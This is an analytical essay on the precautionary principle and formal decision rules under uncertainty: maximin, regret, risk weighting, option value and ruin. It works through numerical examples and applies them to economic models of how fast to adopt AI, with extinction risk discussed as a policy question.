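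Minimax regret is a different cautious rule. People who follow it choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best possible outcome in the same circumstances. If the technology proves benign, release would have been best, so the trial has a regret of 20 − 12 = 8 and abandonment a regret of 20. If it proves harmful, abandonment would have been best, so release has a regret of 150 and the trial a regret of 5. They would therefore choose the trial, whose largest regret is 8.

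The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even if that option is rejected. Suppose the company could also sell a defence against such technologies, which would lose 10 if they are benign and earn 20 if they are harmful. The best payoff in the harmful case rises from 0 to 20, so the largest regrets become 170 for release, 25 for the trial, 20 for abandonment and 30 for the defence. Under minimax regret, the company should now abandon the technology, even though it would not sell the defence.

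The last column suits people who have some idea of the probability but no exact figure. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of harm lies between 2% and 30%. Under a rule that decision theorists call gamma-maximin, we calculate each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in that range and choose the option with the highest result. Full release scores (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 150) = −31 and the trial scores 6.9, so the rule favours the trial. Stewart (2024) explains in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that gamma-maximin gives the same answer as expected value when the experts settle on a single probability, and the same answer as ordinary maximin when they cannot rule out any probability. In this example, gamma-maximin would recommend abandonment only if the experts' range extended above about 71%.

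### When every option could cause harm

Abandonment looks safe in the table only because its payoff is 0 in both cases. Real precautions can do harm, as the deaths after Japan's reactor shutdown showed. The oldest objections to the precautionary principle are based on this risk.

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever it is merely possible that an activity will cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain his comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. Manson similarly argues that, for all anyone knows, the remedy will itself lead to a catastrophe.

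The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalises the objection. He argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent (Sunstein, *Precautions & nature*, 2008) because they forbid every option, including the precautions they call for. If a government had to avoid any step that creates a risk, it could neither approve a new drug, which might have side effects, nor delay it, because patients might die waiting. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time.

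The test of realistic possibility rules out most of Manson's cases, since few precautions have a credible chance of destroying the world. Sunstein's remain, because the side effects of precautions are often well documented. Maximin is another way to avoid the paralysis. It ranks the options instead of forbidding them, so one always comes first. But anyone using maximin must also count the harms of precaution, which is what Hansson means when he concludes that precaution must apply symmetrically. If abandoning the technology would cause a loss of 30 because patients would go without a treatment, abandonment would have a worse worst case than the trial, and maximin would recommend the trial.

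Steel rejects two other replies to the charge of incoherence. The first is that a precaution always concerns a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel answers that people setting rules for prescribing antibiotics have no good reason to ignore resistance. The second reply is that people have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to prevent it. Steel points out that this counts against regulators, because passing a regulation is an action and they cause any harm it does.

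Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, answered by restricting maximin to cases where it seems reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he proposed what Steel summarises as four conditions:

- people know nothing about the probabilities of the possible outcomes
- the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe
- the precaution costs very little
- every alternative to the precaution might end in catastrophe.

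Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic, as Hopster notes. Under these conditions, maximin would not justify abandoning the technology in the table, because the trial also avoids the risk of catastrophe and abandonment may give up a benefit of 20. If people had to choose between only the trial and full release, and knew nothing about the probabilities, Gardiner's conditions could support the trial, provided that giving up 8 counts as a small loss.

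His critics think this protects the rule from objections only by making it nearly useless. Steel observes that several decision rules agree in the cases Gardiner allows, and all four rules in the table do rank the trial above full release. Agreement in these easy cases doesn't help anyone choose a rule when a precaution is expensive or might fail. Sunstein similarly objects that everybody would accept a nearly free measure that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but governments seldom have one.

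*There is no core to precaution* makes a different objection, that no single formula covers all precautionary practices and that they can't be arranged on a scale from weak to strong. Its example is navigation, where people take different kinds of precaution at different stages, from first facing a dilemma to resolving it. The view is plausible as a description. A captain who posts a lookout and one who slows down in fog are both being careful, but in ways that have little in common. Against such views, Steel argues that something must make all these practices precautionary, or else a treaty that calls for precaution would require nothing in particular.

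Steel's answer is to define proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the threat, by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a measure must not also recommend against that measure. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the measures that pass this test. One version of the principle is "if an activity might cause a loss of 100 or more, replace it with something that could not". In the table, this version rules out full release but allows both the trial and abandonment. Efficiency therefore favors the trial, which costs less. If the trial could also cause a loss of 100, this version would rule it out too. If abandonment could as well, this version could not justify any measure, and people would need one that required stronger evidence of harm.

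This answers Sunstein, because a version that forbids everything can no longer be used to justify a decision. But people still have to choose a version, and two honest officials could choose different ones and reach opposite decisions. Steel limits this choice by also ruling out versions that let scientific uncertainty justify endless delay. That excludes the most timid versions but still leaves a good deal to judgment.

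Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can remove this vagueness without making the principle less plausible. They test the Wingspread statement, which does not specify who pays for the precautions or what to do when health and the environment conflict, for example if a genetically modified crop would feed hungry people but harm wildlife. It also leaves open whether a precaution means giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm or arranging to repair it. Each time they make the wording more exact, they find a new objection.

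### Peterson's impossibility results

Martin Peterson thinks the precautionary principle should only guide what we believe, and he tried to refute every version of it as a decision rule at once. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006), he looked for a rule so modest that any defender of precaution would have to accept it, then proved that it conflicts with other principles of rational choice. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. He proved two theorems, and the rule he tested in the first is easier to give up than the one in the second.

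That rule tells people to prefer whichever option is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and to treat two options as equally good if their chances are the same. For example, one dam might have a 2% chance of a flood that kills a thousand people and a 1% chance of a flood that kills a million, while a second dam has a 1% chance of the smaller flood and a 2% chance of the larger. Each has a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so people who follow the rule must be indifferent between them. But the second dam is twice as likely to kill a million people, so anyone who thinks that a worse outcome should be less likely must prefer the first. Defenders of precaution can avoid this problem by dropping the claim that equal chances make options equally good, since few of them need that claim.

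Peterson's other theorem uses a more careful rule. Suppose two options could each lead to a fatal outcome, the outcomes are equally bad, and neither probability is negligible. If one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to be fatal, the rule requires people to reject it.

| Policy | Catastrophe (−150) | No benefit (0) | Full benefit (+20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 90% | 8% |
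| Bold | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Suppose that a 2% chance is not negligible and that a difference of two percentage points is large enough to matter. Peterson's precautionary rule then excludes the bold policy, whatever its benefits. But the bold policy makes the full benefit more than ten times as likely, and someone may think that this makes up for the extra danger. The expected values, −1.4 for the cautious policy and 12 for the bold one, support this view. Anyone who accepts the bold policy for this reason has to reject Peterson's rule.

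Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives AI research as an example of a trade-off that most people accept. They know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and research plausibly increases those risks, but they still support the research because they hope for fewer road deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

Peterson assumed more in his proof than the example requires. He assumed that people can rank all options, and that better prospects elsewhere can exactly balance some increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Steel objected that exact balance makes no sense when people have only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", or "good" and "excellent". Stefánsson replies that the balance need not be exact, because the theorem still holds if better prospects can equal or outweigh the added danger.

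Stefánsson also examines two ways of softening the principle so that it permits some trade-offs, and finds a problem with each. One is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that differences below one percentage point don't count, and that policies A, B and C have a 2%, 2.6% and 3.2% chance of catastrophe, each bringing much larger benefits than the one before. A planner would prefer B to A and C to B. But C is 1.2 points more dangerous than A, so she must also prefer A to C, which means that whichever policy she chooses, she prefers another.

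Alternatively, the regulator could ignore any chance of catastrophe below a fixed threshold, such as 1%. She would then approve a useful product with a 0.8% chance of causing one, and then another like it. Together they would have about a 1.6% chance, so she would have rejected them as a pair. To avoid this, she would have to assess every product she will ever regulate at the same time, which is impossible. Hansson noticed the same problem with maximin, under which a series of individually cautious decisions can be reckless overall.

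### Does the proof assume too much?

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes Peterson's premises rather than his logic. His main objection is that the proof lets better prospects make up for a higher chance of catastrophe, which assumes that people can weigh ordinary benefits against fatal outcomes. Many defenders of precaution deny that they can. Boyer-Kassem thinks the principle rests on the belief that some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary benefit to make up for. He adds that it may be unfair to set an economic gain in one place against lives lost in another. He isn't surprised that Peterson found a contradiction, because Peterson combined two opposite views of value.

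He also objects that Peterson's rule is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. For example, there might be two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first has a 10% chance of killing the repair team, through a single kind of accident. The second could kill them through any of five kinds, each with a chance of about 6%, for a total of about 30%. Someone following Peterson's rule would compare 10% with 6% and choose the second repair, even though it is about three times as dangerous.

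Stefánsson answers that accidents with the same result should count as one, and that the rule then leads to the right choice. He admits that this doesn't help when the accidents differ in severity, so he confines the rule to options with a single fatal outcome each. He argues that this restricted rule is enough for the refutation, because a general principle that gives a wrong answer in simple cases is wrong.

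The remaining objection is that Peterson's argument requires a list of possible outcomes, but Boyer-Kassem points out that many writers consider precaution most important when people can't draw up such a list. For example, nobody who assessed CFCs in 1930 would have listed damage to the ozone layer. Stefánsson concedes that the theorems don't cover these cases, though he notes that nobody has yet found a plausible and precise decision rule for them, cautious or otherwise.

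Stewart argues that the objection about comparability does not save the rule. He asks only which options are acceptable, so he doesn't need to assume that people can rank every option. The bold policy can be acceptable without being better than the cautious one, or even equally good. A person who cannot compare a gain in prosperity with a loss of safety may see no reason to exclude either policy. But Peterson's rule excludes the bold policy, so the contradiction remains. Stewart also assumes only that people can compare the probabilities of the events in question, not of all events.

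Stewart's version is hard to rebut because it needs just one such pair of options. A defender of the rule has to say that an option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is never even acceptable, however large its benefit. It isn't enough to reply that most benefits are incomparable with catastrophe, or that trade-offs are usually wrong.

The theorems therefore show that two beliefs are inconsistent with each other: that people must always reject an option that is sufficiently more likely to bring an equally bad catastrophe, and that they may sometimes accept that option for its benefits. Boyer-Kassem is right that someone who refuses every trade-off of this kind can hold the rule consistently. But most defenders of precaution, including Steel, don't want to be absolutists, so they need another rule.

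The theorems do not rule out several forms of precaution. They do not apply to the procedural and evidential readings of the principle, which are not rules for choosing between options. They also do not apply when people cannot make even rough comparisons of likelihood. Two decision rules that Stewart discusses avoid the contradiction by requiring people to consider benefits and catastrophes in a fixed order.

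Under his own proposal, people consider trade-offs first, keeping every option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability they consider credible. They then apply gamma-maximin to the remaining options. In the table at the start, with a chance of harm between 2% and 30%, full release passes the first step because it is best below about 5%, and the trial passes because it is best above that. Abandonment is never best in this range, so it is eliminated. The second step selects the trial because its lowest expected value is 6.9, compared with −31 for full release.

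Paul Bartha and several co-authors reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected value second. If only a loss of 100 or more counts as a catastrophe, this order also leads to the trial, because full release is ruled out first and the trial then has a higher expected value than abandonment. The two approaches give different answers when the danger is small. If every credible estimate put the chance of harm between 2% and 4%, Stewart's rule would recommend full release, which has the highest expected value throughout that range. People who put avoiding catastrophe first would still choose the trial, even if the chance of harm were one in a million, unless they treated such small chances as negligible.

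### Two reasons to give bad outcomes more weight

Hans Jonas wrote that people should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell complain that he did not explain how much more. The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way to measure this. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she distinguishes two attitudes that could justify giving the worst outcomes special attention.

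Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. For example, many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a jar with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a jar whose mixture they don't know, and they also prefer the first jar when betting on black. They treat an unknown probability as if it were unfavourable, as gamma-maximin requires. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known exactly.

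Buchak (2019) gives a formula for risk avoidance in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. For an option with two possible outcomes, let p be the probability of the better one. The value of the option is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², the better outcome counts for less. With a 10% chance of harm, p is 0.9 and r(p) is 0.81, so full release is worth −150 + (0.81 × 170) = −12.3 and the trial is worth −5 + (0.81 × 17), or about 8.8. Full release was worth slightly more than abandonment on expected value, but it is now much worse.

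The two attitudes lead to different choices when the danger is small and well understood. Suppose the chance of harm is known to be exactly 4%. Full release then has an expected value of 13.2, compared with 11.3 for the trial. Ambiguity aversion makes no difference when the probability is known, so an ambiguity-averse person chooses full release. A risk-avoidant person values full release at 6.7 and the trial at 10.7, so she runs the trial.

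Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it picks out the ethical facts that the principle's supporters should care about. This argument has some merit, since a person who fears a disaster that would kill millions is unlikely to be reassured by learning that its probability is exactly 4%. It is also disputed whether ambiguity aversion is rational at all. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) suggests that people facing unknown probabilities should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, though he accepts that such choices can break the usual standards of consistency.

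If risk avoidance is a personal attitude, though, it isn't obvious why a government should adopt it. Buchak answers that when we decide for other people without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. In her carpool example, a driver whose rear seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need it to arrive late because she stopped to repair the belts. Future people can't give permission, so we should be very cautious about policies that endanger them.

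She illustrates the rule with invented figures for climate policy. If emissions stay unlimited, future people face a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise gain 500. If governments limit emissions, the chance of disaster falls to 1% and the gain to 0. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected value, −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, which she considers close to the limit of reasonable caution, the values are about −764 for unlimited emissions and −248 for limited emissions, so limiting emissions is better.

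The carpool example does not settle the matter, because Buchak admits she cannot explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. Patients dying while they wait for a treatment might well complain about too much caution. Her rule is most convincing when the losses fall on people who have no say and the benefits go mainly to others.

Unlike maximin, Buchak's approach limits caution. Buchak regards maximin as unreasonable because it gives all the weight to the worst outcome. A person with r(p) = p^2.5 gives 82% of the weight to the worse half of the possibilities. In the opening example, with a 10% chance of harm, someone would need an exponent of about 12 to prefer abandonment to the trial, which means giving more than 99.9% of the weight to the worse half.

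Buchak's rule also meets Peterson's conditions on rational choice, because it still gives every benefit some weight. Of the two policies in Peterson's case, someone with r(p) = p² prefers the bold one, which has a value of 4.4 against −5.8 for the other. Buchak's rule therefore avoids the contradiction, but only because it doesn't satisfy Peterson's precautionary rule. Anyone who adopts Buchak's rule has to accept that a large enough benefit can justify a higher chance of catastrophe.

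### What each form of precaution requires people to accept

Most of these rules recommend the same option in the opening example, but their defenders commit themselves to different things.

| Form of precaution | Choice in the opening example | What its defenders must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Abandonment | Giving up any benefit to make the worst outcome slightly less bad |
| Minimax regret | Contained trial | An option that nobody wants can change the choice |
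| Gamma-maximin | Contained trial | The most pessimistic credible estimate decides |
| Stewart's two steps | Contained trial | Full release, if it is best on every credible estimate |
| Catastrophe first, expected value second | Contained trial | No benefit can justify a higher chance of catastrophe |
| Risk avoidance | Contained trial | A large enough benefit can justify a higher chance of catastrophe |
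| Steel's consistency and efficiency | Contained trial | People must judge which version of the principle suits the case |

Precaution can therefore be coherent, though no version gives its defenders everything they might want. Maximin is hard to defend outside Gardiner's narrow conditions. Putting catastrophe first is consistent, but few people could live by it, since almost any large undertaking slightly raises the chance of some disaster. Gamma-maximin and Stewart's two steps are more defensible when people can agree on a range of probabilities, and risk avoidance is defensible even when they know the exact probability. Someone can combine these by calculating the risk-weighted value at the least favourable probability in the range.

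All of the defensible rules still require judgment about the facts. With gamma-maximin, whoever sets the upper end of the range largely determines the result, so a company allowed to exclude pessimistic estimates can get almost any answer it likes. With risk avoidance, somebody has to decide how much extra weight bad outcomes deserve, without being able to ask future people.

The case for the trial also depends on its possible loss staying small. Under minimax regret, abandonment becomes the better choice if the trial could lose more than 20 instead of 5. That threshold is 28 under gamma-maximin, about 40 under risk avoidance with r(p) = p^2.5 and a 10% chance of harm, and 78 under expected-value maximisation. More cautious rules therefore require better containment, and a trial that nobody can end may be no safer than full release.

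## When is it better to wait or go slowly in order to learn?

So far the company has had to make one final choice. In practice it could also postpone the release, or start small and decide later. Suppose there are two periods, and a benign technology yields 10 in each period after its release. A harmful one causes a loss of 150 once released, and the chance of harm is again 10%. Releasing now still has an expected value of 3, because a benign technology yields the same total of 20 as before.

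If the company waits one period and learns the truth, it will release the technology only if it is benign, earning 10 in the remaining time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it learns nothing, a release in the second period would be worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = −6. It would do better never to release, so waiting without learning is worth 0. If the chance of learning the truth during the wait is s, waiting is worth 9s, which is more than the 3 from releasing immediately only when s is above one in three.

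A contained trial yields 2 in the first period if the technology is benign, loses 5 if it is harmful, and reveals which it is. Its expected value is 0.9 × (2 + 10) − (0.1 × 5) = 10.3.

| Course of action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 |
| Run a trial, learn the truth, then decide | 10.3 |
| Run a trial and learn nothing | 1.3 |
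| Run a trial and learn the truth, but release whatever the result | −4.7 |

Control requires being able both to learn from a trial and to act on what is learned, and nearly all of the trial's value comes from having both abilities. Each of the last two rows removes one of them. A company that can stop but learns nothing from its trial, like Wiener's patient without sensation, will stop and keep only the small first-period return of 1.3. A company that learns the truth but can't act on it, like his patient without movement, would have done better to abandon the technology at the start. This might happen if the company has already promised the product to its customers.

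### How well must a trial contain the harm?

Trials can also fail to contain the harm. Let q be the chance that harm from a harmful technology escapes the trial and causes the full loss of 150 instead of 5. The technology is harmful one time in ten, so the extra loss of 145 reduces the trial's expected value to 10.3 − 14.5q. The trial is better than informed waiting only if q is below 1.3/14.5, or about 9%.

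The limit is this strict because the trial's only advantage over informed waiting is the 1.3 it earns in the first period. If waiting would teach the company nothing, the best alternative is to release now for 3, and the trial remains better until q reaches about 50%. How good the containment has to be therefore depends on whether people could learn the same thing more safely, and on the size of the possible harm. With a possible loss of 1,500, the trial would beat informed waiting only if q were below 0.9%.

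### Option value

Someone making an ordinary cost-benefit calculation in this example would compare releasing now (3) with never releasing (0), and approve the release. This overlooks the option to wait and decide later, which is lost once the release happens. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, found this mistake in decisions about developing natural areas, such as whether to dam a scenic canyon. A canyon left alone this year can still be dammed next year, but nobody can restore a flooded one. The result is known as the irreversibility effect, which Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe as a bias against conservation in any calculation that ignores the permanence of development.

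Arrow and Fisher corrected the bias by adding a term they called quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that people can still use if they have not yet developed the land. In the two-period example it is 9, the difference between waiting with and without learning. Once the company subtracts this from the value of releasing now, the release no longer looks worthwhile. Being able to wait and learn also lowers the highest acceptable chance of harm. Releasing now is better than never releasing if that chance is below about 12%, but it is better than waiting to learn only if the chance is below 6.25%.

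None of this requires risk aversion. Every figure above is an expected value, and Saphores and Carr confirm that quasi-option value exists without it. Quasi-option value is therefore a less controversial basis for precaution than maximin or Buchak's risk weighting, since even someone who cares only about averages should give something up to keep a choice open.

The term "irreversible" still needs some care because, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis instead of working this afternoon, he will never get the afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody will have that oil when they otherwise would have.

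Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who stress irreversibility mean one of two things. The first is option value. When regulators don't know how large a loss will be or when it will come, they should be willing to pay something to stay flexible, much as an investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine now. The second is that some losses, such as the disappearance of a species, his main example, are different in kind from what people would get in exchange. He thinks people misunderstand such a loss if they treat it as just a sum of money, though he doesn't claim that a species is infinitely valuable.

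These two meanings support different conclusions. Option value gives a reason to spend more on precaution, and the amount depends on how much people expect to learn. If nothing more could be learned about a species, postponing its extinction would have no option value, but the loss would be just as distinctive. So Sunstein says his second meaning does not favour any particular policy. The precautionary argument for control concerns what people may find out later, so it relies mostly on option value.

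### When the irreversibility effect fails

Precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that replaces its coal plants to cut emissions can't get its money back if the climate proves less sensitive than feared. Saphores and Carr study this case, in which both the pollution and the spending are hard to undo, and find no simple rule in favour of acting early. When uncertainty about the stock of pollution is small, lasting pollution is a reason to act early, but unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait. When that uncertainty is large enough, they conclude that emissions should fall immediately.

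The effect can also fail when development itself produces information. Arrow and Fisher considered only full development or none, and assumed that people would gain knowledge either way. If people can learn about a canyon's geology only by digging, some digging may be worthwhile for what it reveals.

A less obvious difficulty arises when people can make up for early use by using less later. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much has accumulated. It compares two societies that hold the same beliefs about the danger today. One expects research results before the second period, while the other expects to learn nothing. The question is whether the society that expects to learn should use less of the good now.

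The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much the society uses today. The information will let it match its later use to the real danger, so it will be better off on average and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future will also vary more, because it will use a great deal if the news is good and very little if it is bad. People who save against an uncertain future would respond to that variation by using less now.

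Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v(c), which gives the value people place on consuming an amount c. Gollier and colleagues use two standard measures of the function's shape.

- Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. It measures how much someone dislikes a gamble of a given size.
- Absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. It measures how strongly someone saves more when future income becomes less certain.

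Here v′, v″ and v‴ are the first, second and third derivatives of v. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A).

A common assumption in economics is that people feel the same about losing a given percentage of what they have, whether they are rich or poor. Their relative risk aversion is then a constant, γ, and utility has the form c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Differentiating gives

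v′ = c^(−γ)

v″ = −γc^(−γ−1)

v‴ = γ(γ + 1)c^(−γ−2)

so A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition P > 2A becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which holds only if γ is below 1. If γ equals 1, the two effects cancel and the prospect of research makes no difference. If γ is above 1, it is a reason to use more of the suspect good now.

In one simulation, with γ at 0.5, better information reduces the best first-period use of the substance from 10 to 4. That level falls below 2 if people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. With γ at 2, better information raises the best first-period use when people can always compensate later, and may raise or lower it when they can't.

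This counts against the view that expected research always favours caution. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ between 0.1 and 100, and say that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. The condition is decisive only for a particular family of utility functions, for small risks, and for dangers with only two possible levels of damage. Outside those cases, the prospect of learning can favour either more or less caution.

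But the result concerns only how the prospect of learning changes the right amount of prevention. A danger may justify a lot of prevention whatever people expect to learn. The condition also does not undermine the two-period example, because the company there cannot offset a harmful release by releasing less of something later. The harder it is to compensate for a mistake, the less the conclusion depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, nevertheless conclude that the general advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because effects of this kind can outweigh option value.

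### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject this sort of balancing for one class of dangers. They call an outcome ruin if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep playing. Small chances of ruin accumulate, even though each may look acceptable. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk of ruin 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined (1 − 0.999^1,000). If the exposures never end, ruin is practically certain.

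Taleb and colleagues argue that permanently destroying a whole system is an infinite harm. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, so they conclude that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They would therefore require whoever proposes an action with such a risk to show that it is almost certainly safe before anyone takes it.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" reserves its strict rule for the very few technologies whose harm could spread through a whole system, such as the world's ecosystems or the human population. It leaves small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident would stay local and engineers have studied the technology thoroughly. It applies the strict rule to genetically modified crops because they can cross with wild plants and spread until they can't be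 recalled.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the same risk recurring many times. If people started with a 0.1% risk and learned enough from each exposure to halve the next one, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%, however long they went on. Taleb and colleagues would answer that nobody learns from ruin, since the evidence comes too late. That is right, but people can sometimes learn from smaller failures of the same kind. Their own account of progress relies on this, as they favour small changes whose mistakes stay local and which everyone else can learn from.

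The claim that ruin is infinitely bad causes more trouble. It implies that a 10% chance of ruin and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller chance. Defenders of the argument could more sensibly tell people to make ruin as unlikely as possible, but then they would have to count the ruin that might come from holding back.

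Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose a society faces a 0.2% chance of ruin every year from causes such as pandemics, and a new technology would halve that risk but carry a one-off 5% risk of ruin. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 18% without the technology and 14% with it. Over ten years, it is about 2% without it and 6% with it. In this invented example, accepting a one-off risk is safer than waiting if the existing danger lasts long enough.

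Taleb and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people may starve without genetically modified crops. They compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette, and argue that hunger results mainly from bad policy, such as the American practice of turning corn into fuel. This reply is fair where a safer remedy exists, but it doesn't help when every option carries some risk of ruin. Several people who write about advanced AI think humanity is in that position.

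### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

The result in the two-period example depended heavily on whether waiting would reveal the truth. Two economic models of AI lead to opposite recommendations largely because they differ on this point.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage also grows with the technology's capability. For example, a system that writes more persuasive text can spread more persuasive lies.

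People learn about the danger simply because time passes. If the chance of an eventual disaster is 20% at first, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, then 20 years without one reduce the chance to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. At each moment, a planner acting for society compares a sector's immediate gain from switching to the new technology with the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

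Adoption is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the old technology improves by 2% a year, damage is one to five times a sector's output, and a sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its capacity for damage grows faster along with its benefits, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little. The planner is neutral toward risk, so the caution comes entirely from the chance of getting stuck.

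Private firms would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would have to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Gollier and Treich likewise argue in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

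The result would not hold under several different assumptions. If every sector could switch back, there would be no reason to delay a more productive technology. If the damage were smaller than the technology's own output, faster improvement would speed up adoption instead of slowing it. Acemoglu and Lensman add that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them.

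In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people find out about harm only through use, not through what the paper calls "lab learning". The model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI proves harmful, damage d that is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator discovers this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. The regulator therefore learns nothing if nobody uses AI, and is certain to learn whether it is harmful if the whole economy does.

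Suppose the benefit b is 10, the damage d is 50, the chance of harm is 30%, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Full use yields 10 − (0.3 × 50) = −5 on average in the first period. If people can stop using AI once they discover the harm, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 on average. The total is 1.3, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to learn.

If people can't stop, the answer changes.

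| Chance of harm | Best first-period use if people can stop | Best first-period use if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Half |
| 30% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

These entries are based on Gans's payoff equations because two of the formulas in his January 2024 draft contain algebra errors. They show that learning through use justifies rapid adoption only where people can reverse the adoption or where the danger is small. The middle entry in the last column is closest to the argument for human control. When learning requires use and use is hard to undo, people should use only as much of the technology as they need to learn from it.

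Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and for these his assumption is often more realistic. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how schools will change once most pupils rely on a chatbot. But he also assumes that widespread use exposes the harm within one period. If a harm took as long to appear as mesothelioma does, a first period without visible harm would be almost no evidence of safety, and by the time people discovered the harm they might be unable to stop using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption suits dangers that testers can look for before release, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid.

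### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Neither model handles human extinction satisfactorily, because both subtract damage from output as if enough growth could make up for it. The economist Charles Jones addressed this in work published in 2023 and 2024. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, AI in his model raises the growth rate but has a small probability of killing everyone. Whether to use AI then depends heavily on relative risk aversion, the γ of the earlier formula, and on whether the value people can get from consumption has an upper limit.

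In a simplified example, a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it, and AI would either multiply consumption by ten or kill everyone. With γ at 1, the tenfold increase raises the value of a year from 6 to 6 + ln 10, or 8.3, so people should accept a risk of extinction up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. If consumption rose a thousandfold instead, the limit would be above 50%. With γ at 2, the value of a year can't exceed 7 however rich people become, so they should not accept a risk above about 14%.

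Higher risk aversion thus favours caution here, whereas in the model of Gollier and colleagues it weakened the case for acting before research results are in. These findings are consistent because Gollier and colleagues asked how the prospect of learning should change what people do now, while Jones asks whether growth is worth a chance of death.

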